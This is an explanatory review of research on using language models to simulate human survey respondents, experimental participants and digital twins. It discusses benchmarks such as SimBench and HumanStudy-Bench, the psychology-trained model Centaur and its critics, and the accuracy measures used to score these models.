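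SimBench gives four reasons to think contamination is limited. Most of the data sit in specialised files that ordinary web scrapers can't read. A model that had seen individual answers would still have to add them up for each group. Scores on the American opinion survey are only around 60, when memorisation should bring them close to 100. Finally, scores rise with model size across many datasets, which suggests a real ability.

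The first two reasons are stronger for narrow groups than for whole populations. The American questions come from Pew Research Center, which publishes the overall percentages in readable reports, so a model wouldn't have to calculate them. A score of 60 could also reflect partial memory, and larger models tend to memorise more as well as reason better. Polls taken after a model's training ended would be a much better test, since the model could not have seen their results.

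## Predicting the results of whole experiments

The strongest evidence for broad simulation comes from studies that test treatment effects, which SimBench does not measure. A model that could predict these effects across many studies would be useful even if it often misjudged people's actual answers.

### Seventy survey experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, which means they filed their plans in advance. This makes it harder to report only favorable results. The experiments had 105,165 participants and measured 476 treatment effects.

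The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the survey question, then had it estimate the respondent's answer. They compared the simulated answers between conditions to predict the effects.

The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. Part of the remaining disagreement is sampling error in the human results, which would have come out slightly differently with other participants. The usual way to allow for this is

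r_adjusted = r / √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured effects that isn't sampling error. Ku and colleagues quote the adjusted correlation, 0.91, which implies a reliability of about 0.87.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in GPT-4's training data. That data surely included similar experiments, but human experts have also read about similar experiments.

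GPT-4 also matched or beat the human forecasters in the study. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

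Ashokkumar and colleagues published an expanded version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in *Nature* in 2026. The correlations remained high, including for open-weight models, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Bickley notes in a commentary that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. Predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples than for other groups.

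A correlation across 70 experiments, however, reflects both how well a model predicts which experiments have large effects and how well it predicts which message within an experiment works best. Someone choosing between messages needs the second ability. Megastudies, which test many interventions at once, are a better test of it, and the *Nature* version includes 15 of them with 606 effects. The correlations for these megastudies were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

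### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. A correlation can't reveal this, as four invented messages show.

| Message | Real effect, in points | Predicted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 12 |

The correlation is 0.99 because the predictions increase almost linearly with the real effects. Someone who only wants the best message would correctly choose D. But a health department that needs a gain of at least eight points to justify a campaign would run D based on the prediction and gain only six.

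Halving every prediction would nearly correct the exaggeration in this table, but in practice this works only if the exaggeration is the same for other models and experiments. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that the exaggeration varied greatly between models. In their experiment, 522 Americans rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI system's credibility label, such as "Accurate" or "Unverified". Three models then gave a rating for each person and headline, given the person's politics and sometimes their age, gender and education.

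Adding the labels changed the average rating in the same direction for people and all three models. Hoq and Weninger report the size of this change as a share of the variation in ratings. The second column of the table converts that share into standard deviations, assuming the two groups are the same size. The last column shows how much more accurate people found headlines that favoured their own political side than those that favoured the other.

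| | Variation explained by labels | Approximate change, in standard deviations | Gap between own and other side, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | 0.90 | about 0 |

GPT-5.2 was close to people on both measures, so halving its predictions would have made them worse. Llama exaggerated the effect of the labels about eightfold. Under-dispersion may explain part of this, because the same change in points counts as a larger effect when the ratings vary less. Llama's ratings also did not depend on which side a headline favoured, which contradicts Hoq and Weninger's summary that every model got the direction of both effects right.

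Models are also worse at predicting who will react to a treatment than whether people react on average. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 replayed 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect depends on another factor, as when a message persuades the young but not the old. GPT-4 also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

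### Replaying classic studies

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) is a more varied test built from 12 famous studies, four in each of three domains. The studies of individual cognition include anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. The strategic studies include bargaining and beauty contest games, and the social studies include an experiment on how people form an impression of someone's personality. Simulated participants go through each study's procedure, and the software then runs the original statistical tests on their answers.

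The main score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each test, the researchers calculate the probability that an effect exists, π_h from the human data and π_a from the simulated data. The score is the probability that both have an effect or neither does:

S = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the simulated data make it 80% likely, the score is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.79. If the simulated data are inconclusive (π_a = 0.5), the score is 0.5 regardless of the human result.

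The results are poor by that standard. The researchers tested ten models with four kinds of instruction each, and the best of the 40 combinations scored 0.497, slightly less than a simulation would score if its data were inconclusive on every test.

A second score compares the sizes of the effects, where 1 means they are identical. The predictions for the four messages above have a correlation of 0.99 with the human results, but they would get only about 0.50 on a score of this kind because they are too large. The best combination in HumanStudy-Bench got 0.25. Exaggeration can't be the only problem, because one of the highest scorers had effects that correlated with the human ones at only 0.33.

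The instructions mattered a great deal for some models. This table shows the main score for four of them.

| | No instructions | "Act as a human participant" | Demographic details | Details and life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small Creative | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

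Including demographic details improved results for nine of the ten models, but also adding a life story made no consistent difference. A mix of answers from all ten models scored only about 0.26, apparently because the models' different errors blurred the effects instead of cancelling out.

Models that did well in one domain could do badly in another. Without instructions, Mistral Small Creative had the best score of any single model on the strategic studies, 0.53, but scored only 0.02 on the social ones. Each domain had only four studies, so a different selection could easily change the ranking, but it probably wouldn't fully explain such a wide gap.

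These studies are in many textbooks, so contamination should have helped the models. Evidently, training a model on descriptions of an effect doesn't make its simulated participants show it. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models predict the direction of effects better than they reproduce them when simulating participants. Liu and colleagues also conclude that expensive flagship models do no better than others, but their evidence is weak because they tested only smaller, cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

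### Privacy choices and a misleading score

SP-ABCBench, the security and privacy benchmark in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, includes more everyday decisions. Eleven of its 30 tests come from experiments on behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one, or swap a $10 anonymous gift card for a $12 trackable one. Four tests cover attitudes, and the other 15 cover relationships between variables, such as whether people who worry more about privacy also see more risk.

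The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. Attitude tests had the highest average, 66, which corresponds to simulated averages about 0.7 standard deviations away from the human ones. Behaviour tests had the lowest, 56, but that number says little about how human the behaviour was. Its formula uses r, the rate of a behaviour in one condition divided by the rate in the other, arranged so that r was above 1 for people. When the simulated r is between 1 and 100, the score is

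score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100)

A simulation that shows no effect has an r of 1 and scores 50. The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so larger simulated effects always score higher. If 70% of people reveal something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, a simulation that matched both figures exactly would score 54, while one that produced 70% and 1% would score 96. The benchmark's highest behaviour scores, some above 95, therefore indicate enormous simulated effects, which could be gross exaggerations.

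The behaviour tests show how much a persona can change an effect. In one experiment, people disclosed more when a website displayed a link to its privacy policy. Simulated people whose personas described their general attitude to privacy nearly all gave false information with or without the link. When the personas were about the situation being tested, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. A persona written for one experiment may partly produce the effect the simulation is meant to predict.

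### Many topics, few kinds of decision

The 0.91 correlation comes entirely from survey experiments in the United States. In an experiment on a message about vaccines or taxes, participants read a text and then report an opinion or an intention. Success with both topics is good evidence that a model can predict responses to a message on a new topic, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how a shopper reacts to a higher price or how a player reacts to being cheated.

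HumanStudy-Bench and SP-ABCBench cover more kinds of decisions, and their results are worse or hard to interpret. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) extends the range further by testing simulated individuals in 19 new studies.

Field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings, would be the most useful addition. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested predictions for 276 economics field experiments. *The AI interviewer* puts the accuracy of these predictions at about 78%, with complex social issues among the harder cases. This is encouraging because the outcomes include behaviour, not just stated attitudes. But accuracy counts each prediction as right or wrong, so a model could score well and still be far off about how much people's behaviour changed.

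Training on past experiments may also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. In studies left out of training, their best model's predictions matched the distributions of human answers 36% better than before training. However, a better match to people's answers doesn't guarantee better predictions of treatment effects, as Li and Ji found with climate messages.

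### The case for pilot studies

Many supporters of simulation claim much less than Centaur's makers did. In a 2025 position paper, *LLM social simulations are a promising research method*, Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. They name five problems they consider solvable, which Ku and colleagues list as diversity, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), alienness (reaching human-like answers by non-human means) and generalisation to settings the training data cover poorly. They consider generalisation the most fundamental.

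In a 2025 Stanford University article, Anthis said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements, and that "we need social science tools like simulations that can keep pace" with a changing society.

The argument for screening is strong where the model has proved good at ranking. A researcher with 40 possible messages and money to test five can simulate all 40 and test the five most promising on real participants. If the model has exaggerated their effects, the researcher will see that in the human results. The same ability can also be used to choose harmful messages. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine.

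Researchers also use pilots to decide how many people to recruit, and exaggerated effects lead them to recruit too few. An experiment needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. If the real effect is half as large, the chance falls to about 29%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 1,570 people per group. A researcher who plans from simulated effects therefore needs to correct them first, for example with human data, as *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes.

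Screening can also discard messages that would have worked. The human experiment shows when the model ranked a weak message too highly, but researchers don't find out about a good message that ranked too low to be tested. Testing a few low-ranked messages chosen at random would give them some idea of how often this happens.

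## Centaur: a model trained on 160 psychology experiments

Most simulations of experiments use models that learned about people from ordinary text, but Binz and colleagues trained Centaur directly on people's choices. They further trained Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

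To train Centaur, the researchers kept Llama's parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. The model went through the collection once, learning to predict only people's choices, not the text around them. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### What people did in the experiments

Each text covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, what the person saw, every choice and any feedback. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and learn from wins and losses which one pays better. In others, they choose between an 80% chance of 4 points and a guaranteed 3 points, say whether a letter matches the one they saw two letters earlier, predict the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out from a tablet, a fox and a vent.

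Most of the experiments in Psych-101 are about learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues included only experiments that had public records of every choice and could be put into words without losing much information. They still want to add other areas, including social psychology, economic games and the psychology of language, and they left out logical reasoning so that they could test Centaur on it. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists moral dilemmas among the dataset's contents, but Binz and colleagues describe moral decisions as new to Centaur. Psych-101 therefore includes many gambles but little or nothing on morals and cooperation.

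The participants are also disproportionately from rich Western countries, and the texts mostly leave out facts such as age, personality and income. Anyone who builds a digital twin on Centaur has to give it the kind of personal details that were rare in this training data.

### How probable the model finds each choice

To score a model, Binz and colleagues looked at the probability p it had given to the option that the person actually chose. They then averaged the negative logarithm of p over all N choices:

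NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. A model that guesses between two options, giving each a probability of 50%, always scores −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A model that gave the chosen option a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one that gave it 10% scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. It scored 0.44 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models, such as a version of prospect theory for gambles. In terms of probabilities, Centaur typically assigned about 64% to the choice the person actually made, Llama 56% and the specialised models 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which there was such a model.

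This comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately. Here, each specialised model used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the session so far.

### New stories, new structures and new tasks

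Predicting new people in familiar experiments is the easiest test. Binz and colleagues also tried three experiments that differed increasingly from anything in Psych-101.

| | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step treasure hunt | Magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning which option pays best | Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
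| Questions based on a law school admission test | The whole subject, logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur predicted responses better in every comparison, but its largest lead was over a specialised model that barely beat guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. The researchers had fitted that model to a similar task with two options and then applied it to three, so Llama is the more informative comparison there. On the logic questions, the typical probability assigned to the person's actual response rose only from about 15% to 19%.

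Centaur was also tested on six further experiments that were not in its training data, including moral decisions and economic games. It predicted people's choices better than Llama did in five of them. In the sixth, which involved a long sequence of decisions, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14), although the paper describes Centaur as successful in all six.

Binz and colleagues checked each type of experiment in Psych-101 for signs that Llama had memorised the text and found none, so contamination doesn't seem to explain these results.

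### Removing and falsifying the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands the tasks or only exploits statistical patterns in the answers. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves.
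- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false ones. It beat them on two tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues.

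The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. In one of the tasks, people decide which trees to plant, and the record describes each tree, the person's choice, the points it earned and what the other choice would have earned. A human reader could work out the task from that record without instructions. The instruction to answer J is also an odd test of a model that predicts people. If the record shows someone pressing both keys, the model should predict that they will keep doing so, regardless of the instructions.

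Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use some of the information missing from them. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding says the work isn't meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who wasn't involved in either study, thinks the work shifts the burden of proof but doesn't refute the wider programme. Centaur's makers did not respond to Live Science's questions.

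The result is still a concern for anyone who wants to use Centaur to try out experiments. Many treatments change only the instructions, such as by asking people to answer quickly or to think about other players. If Centaur's predictions depend little on the instructions, it may miss the effect of such a change, even if it predicts people well under each version once it is given some of their choices.

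### What earlier choices give away

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of a person's choices. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that knows this habit and nothing about the task scores

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

This is well below the 0.69 for guessing and below the specialised models' average of 0.56. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialised models even without a task description. When they removed the earlier choices, Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks.

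One of Binz and colleagues' own tests supports this. On the choices13k gambles and on choices between money now and money later, they also had Centaur predict each choice separately, without the rest of the session. Centaur then only matched the specialised models, so its whole advantage on these two tasks came from that context.

People have habits, so it is legitimate to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones, and a shop predicting a regular customer's next purchase should use the earlier purchases. But a researcher planning a new experiment has no earlier choices to give the model, so this part of Centaur's advantage disappears.

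Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran the most thorough test of the shortcut argument. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed parts of the text, using eight of the models and 27 experiments. With k options, they measured the share of a model's predictive ability that survived as

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with full text)

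For example, if a model's score on a two-option task worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, R is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84. If the score worsens to 0.69, the level of guessing, R is 0.

| What the models could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same layout, but with vague phrases such as "some points" and "a shape" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
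| Only the earlier choices and a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions lowered the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But without the details of what people saw and won, the models did worse than guessing, which is hard to explain if they rely only on the order of choices. Xie and Zhu's result did hold for the two sequential tasks they had examined, so the shortcut works for some tasks but not for the average one.

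Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. This hardly changed the models' predictions in the odd-one-out task, where the rounds are independent. It did change them in a task where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, so the models had evidently learned when order matters.

Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur itself, which is at least five times the size of their models. A score below guessing means a model was confidently wrong, not just short of information. Some of the loss may also come from the strange wording, because the models had never seen texts with the details blanked out.

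### Predicting a person and acting as one

Researchers distinguish between a model's predictive ability and its generative ability, and a model can have one without the other. Predictive ability is how well Centaur predicts, for example, a person's tenth choice when given the nine that person actually made. Generative ability is how well it simulates a new participant, when the only earlier choices it is given are ones it generated itself.

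Suppose one of two slot machines pays better for 50 rounds and the other for the next 50. A player uses the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and uses the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts the player will repeat their last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the rule plays the game itself, starting with the first machine, it stays there for all 100 rounds and never shows the reaction to the change that the game was designed to study.

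Namazova and colleagues tested both abilities on three tasks. The first was a game like this one, in which the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. The player whose choices the models had to predict was a standard mathematical model of learning, not a person. Centaur predicted those choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it reacted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama's own play looked more natural.

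The second task used data from 31 people, who had either one or six free choices between two machines. People with six choices left try the less promising machine more often, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted these people's choices about as well as a specialised model did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it didn't try the less promising machine more often in long games than in short ones, and its choices didn't improve over the six rounds as people's did.

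The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not been trained on. Players sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, that changes without warning. Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model was better at both predicting people's choices and playing like them.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations. In the game with one or six choices, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, and Centaur explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In the treasure hunt, its simulated players varied in how far they planned ahead, as real players do. The two groups of researchers measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. A simulation can get the average score right while making its choices in the wrong order, so a researcher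 who needs the order to be right can't rely on the average score.

In a third simulation, Centaur predicted the moves of other players in economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other players were human and 35% when they were artificial, much like the people in the original study. In the paper, the 64% figure comes only from this simulation, though Live Science gives "up to 64%" as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments.

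### Memory and reaction times

Another objection is that Centaur lacks basic human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make it behave in wildly implausible ways. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

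A person who hears a long string of digits soon forgets some of them, while a language model can access every digit in its prompt. Psych-101 includes tests of how many digits people can repeat, and Centaur predicts people's answers in those tests better than a specialised model does. It therefore seems to have learned something about how people forget in that experiment, without having a limited memory that would carry over to others.

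Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's probabilities help predict how long people take to choose. People usually take longer when several options seem plausible, so the researchers compared nearly 4 million response times with how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the options. Statistical models based on Centaur's probabilities explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'. This shows that Centaur spreads its probabilities more evenly in roughly the situations where people hesitate. It doesn't mean that Centaur can simulate how long a person would take, and Bowers's tests suggest that it can't.

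These limits also matter outside the laboratory. A simulated customer who remembers every clause of an insurance contract might choose differently from a real customer who has forgotten most of them.

### How far the training carries over

Centaur's developers appear not to have published a direct reply to these criticisms, but they have tested the model on more new tasks. Their second collection, Psych-201, has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz and colleagues report that, on tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10), which is a modest but probably real gain.

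In Oh and Gobet's tests, model size hardly mattered for predicting new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if training adjusted enough new parameters. Size mattered much more on 18 Psych-201 experiments that the models had not seen. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size lowered the NLL.

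| | People in familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training on Psych-101 | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3, after training | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, before training | 0.177 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3, after training | 0.026 | 0.172 |

After training, the small models nearly caught up with the larger ones on familiar experiments but were still far behind on new ones. All 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without this training on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. For a new domain, choosing a larger model can therefore help more than training a small one on experiments from other domains.

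Adding more people from the same Psych-101 experiments brought smaller and smaller gains. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more, but they didn't test this.

Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, about half the 16.56 scored by the ordinary assistant version of Llama. Part of the gap may come from the method of questioning. SimBench also omits earlier choices by the same person, which the tests on Psych-101 and Psych-201 include, so a model that is good at learning a person's habits during a session can't use that skill on a single survey question.

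Centaur also failed on the reworded moral scenarios and didn't reproduce the human pattern in the 11-20 money game. The results show that training on many experiments usually improves a base model's predictions in new ones, but they don't support the claim that Centaur can simulate people in any experiment that can be put into words. For survey questions, an ordinary chatbot may well be the better choice.

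### Prediction and explanation

Even a model that predicted every choice perfectly might not explain how people choose. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note that an aeroplane flies by different means from a bird, so building one doesn't show how birds fly. Similarly, they argue, Centaur is trained to match people's choices, whatever process produces the match.

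To support this, they tested other language models on the two-step treasure hunt. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about its structure. Some predicted people about as well as Centaur did, which is evidence against treating a good match on this task as a sign that Centaur works like a human mind.

Binz and colleagues also used the internal states of Centaur and Llama to predict brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure hunt, and Centaur's states gave better predictions. The best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and people were pressing the buttons with their right hands. The researchers acknowledge that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts which button a person will press. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without Centaur's training could also agree closely with brain activity.

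A model that doesn't explain behaviour can still help researchers find an explanation. Oh and Gobet propose using models like theirs to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a psychological theory predicts much less than the model does, the theory is missing something, and the choices that only the model predicts are a good place to look for it.

Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts. Participants know which expert is most reliable. When prompted to explain people's choices, the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that they pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

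The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture. Each good rating adds

σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, from the best expert to the worst) + (1 − σ) × 1

to a product's score, where σ measures how much a person relies on the better experts. If only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so A comes out ahead when σ is above about 0.62. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Psychologists can also read it, disagree with it and test it on new products, none of which is practical with 70 billion parameters.

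## Digital twins of individuals in 19 new studies

Centaur predicts a person's next choice from earlier choices in the same experiment, while a digital twin usually has to predict answers on a different subject from the ones the person was asked about. If this worked for any subject, a company or a ministry could interview a thousand people once and put new questions to their twins for years.

### The encouraging results

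*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script by sociologists that covers life stories and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Each time the researchers asked a twin a question, they put the person's whole transcript in the model's prompt.

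The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The twins chose the same answers as the participants 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalised accuracy of 85% mentioned earlier, also called relative accuracy. This adjusts for people changing some answers for no obvious reason, which no twin could predict.

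Researchers at Columbia University built a second, public collection called Twin-2K-500, with more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. In its first test, the twins had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* points out that the test used well-known experiments, which the model's training data may have covered, and that the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

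Relative accuracy can also be high without any knowledge of the individual. In a November 2026 rewrite of their paper, Park and colleagues report that predicting the most common answer to each survey question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. People repeated their own answers to this slightly smaller set of questions 79.5% of the time, so this baseline has a relative accuracy of about 75%. An 85% score is therefore useful mostly for the ten points it adds to the baseline.

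### Nineteen new studies

The Columbia researchers then invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, attitudes to hiring algorithms and interest in a job. Each digital twin was GPT-4.1 given about 128,000 characters of one participant's earlier answers, including personality tests, reasoning problems, economic preferences and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product. The twin then answered the same new questions as that participant, in the same experimental condition.

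The researchers measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − average distance between the person's answer and the twin's / length of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. The paper also reports the correlation across participants for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also did.

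| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of their earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 means that the average twin was off by a quarter of the scale, or about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. It sounds high because the measure gives a lot of credit for answers that are close. If people's answers were spread evenly along a slider from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would score 0.75.

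The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, but they beat the model given no information about the person by only 0.014. The difference between the full twins and twins based on demographic facts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

The correlation looks low because it measures only how well the twins' answers track differences between people, not how well they predict what people in general would answer. A correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). On this measure, the earlier answers did help, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. The model without personal information scored above zero only because participants saw different versions of some questions.

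Personal information can improve the correlation while leaving the accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. If both of their demographic twins answer 3, each is off by one point. If their full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they are now in the right order. In the study that measured this feeling, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The right order may be enough for a charity to decide whom to approach first, but not to estimate how many people will donate.

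The correlation is low partly because people are hard to predict. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, on other participants' answers to the same new questions. Even with answers from 650 participants and the same personal information as the twins, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, but only about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins' result is respectable because they needed no answers to the new questions, but their weak correlation limits how many real participants they could replace.

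The twins did less well on group averages. Their averages differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people. A company that only wants the average opinion would therefore usually get a better answer from 50 real customers than from any number of these twins.

### Correlations across questions and across people

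The first version of Park and colleagues' paper reported much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality traits. These aren't comparable with the 0.197, because Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, not across people for each question. An invented example, with agreement rated from 1 to 7, shows how much this matters.

| | Parents should love their children | I enjoy my job | I would like to eat insects |
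|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Same prediction for both | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Across the three questions, the prediction correlates with Anna's answers at more than 0.99 and with Ben's at 0.97. But the prediction is the same for both people, so it can't show which of them enjoys their job more. Nearly everyone agrees with the first statement more than with the third, and a model can predict this without any personal information.

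Something similar happened with real personality scores in the rewritten version of Park and colleagues' paper. Twins based only on demographics had a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 points on a 1-to-5 scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations across people and across questions for twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large. The relevant kind depends on the purpose, but most users of twins want to predict which people will buy, vote or agree, and the correlation across people measures how well twins do that.

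### Which subjects the twins predict better

Among the 164 outcomes, the correlation across people tended to be higher for those involving reasoning or knowledge, people's interactions with technology, and social matters such as handling conflict or judging others' behaviour. It was lower for politics and for questions with a socially desirable answer, such as whether people would be willing to donate their organs. The twins seemed to give the socially desirable answer more often than people did.

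The weak results for politics may be because synthetic polls do best on familiar political questions, and the ones here were less familiar, such as what participants thought of someone who donates to both parties. In a study of hidden fees, conservatives supported government regulation less than liberals did, and the twins exaggerated the liberals' support.

The correlation was also lower when the question varied between participants, as it does in many experiments. The researchers link this to the problem Gui and Toubia found with prices, where changing one detail of a prompt also changes the model's assumptions about other details.

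These comparisons are fairly rough. Only 12 of the outcomes were political, many outcomes belong to several categories, and all of them come from 19 studies, so a few unusual studies could change the pattern. The comparisons also measure how well the twins rank people, not how large the twins' errors are.

### Five distortions

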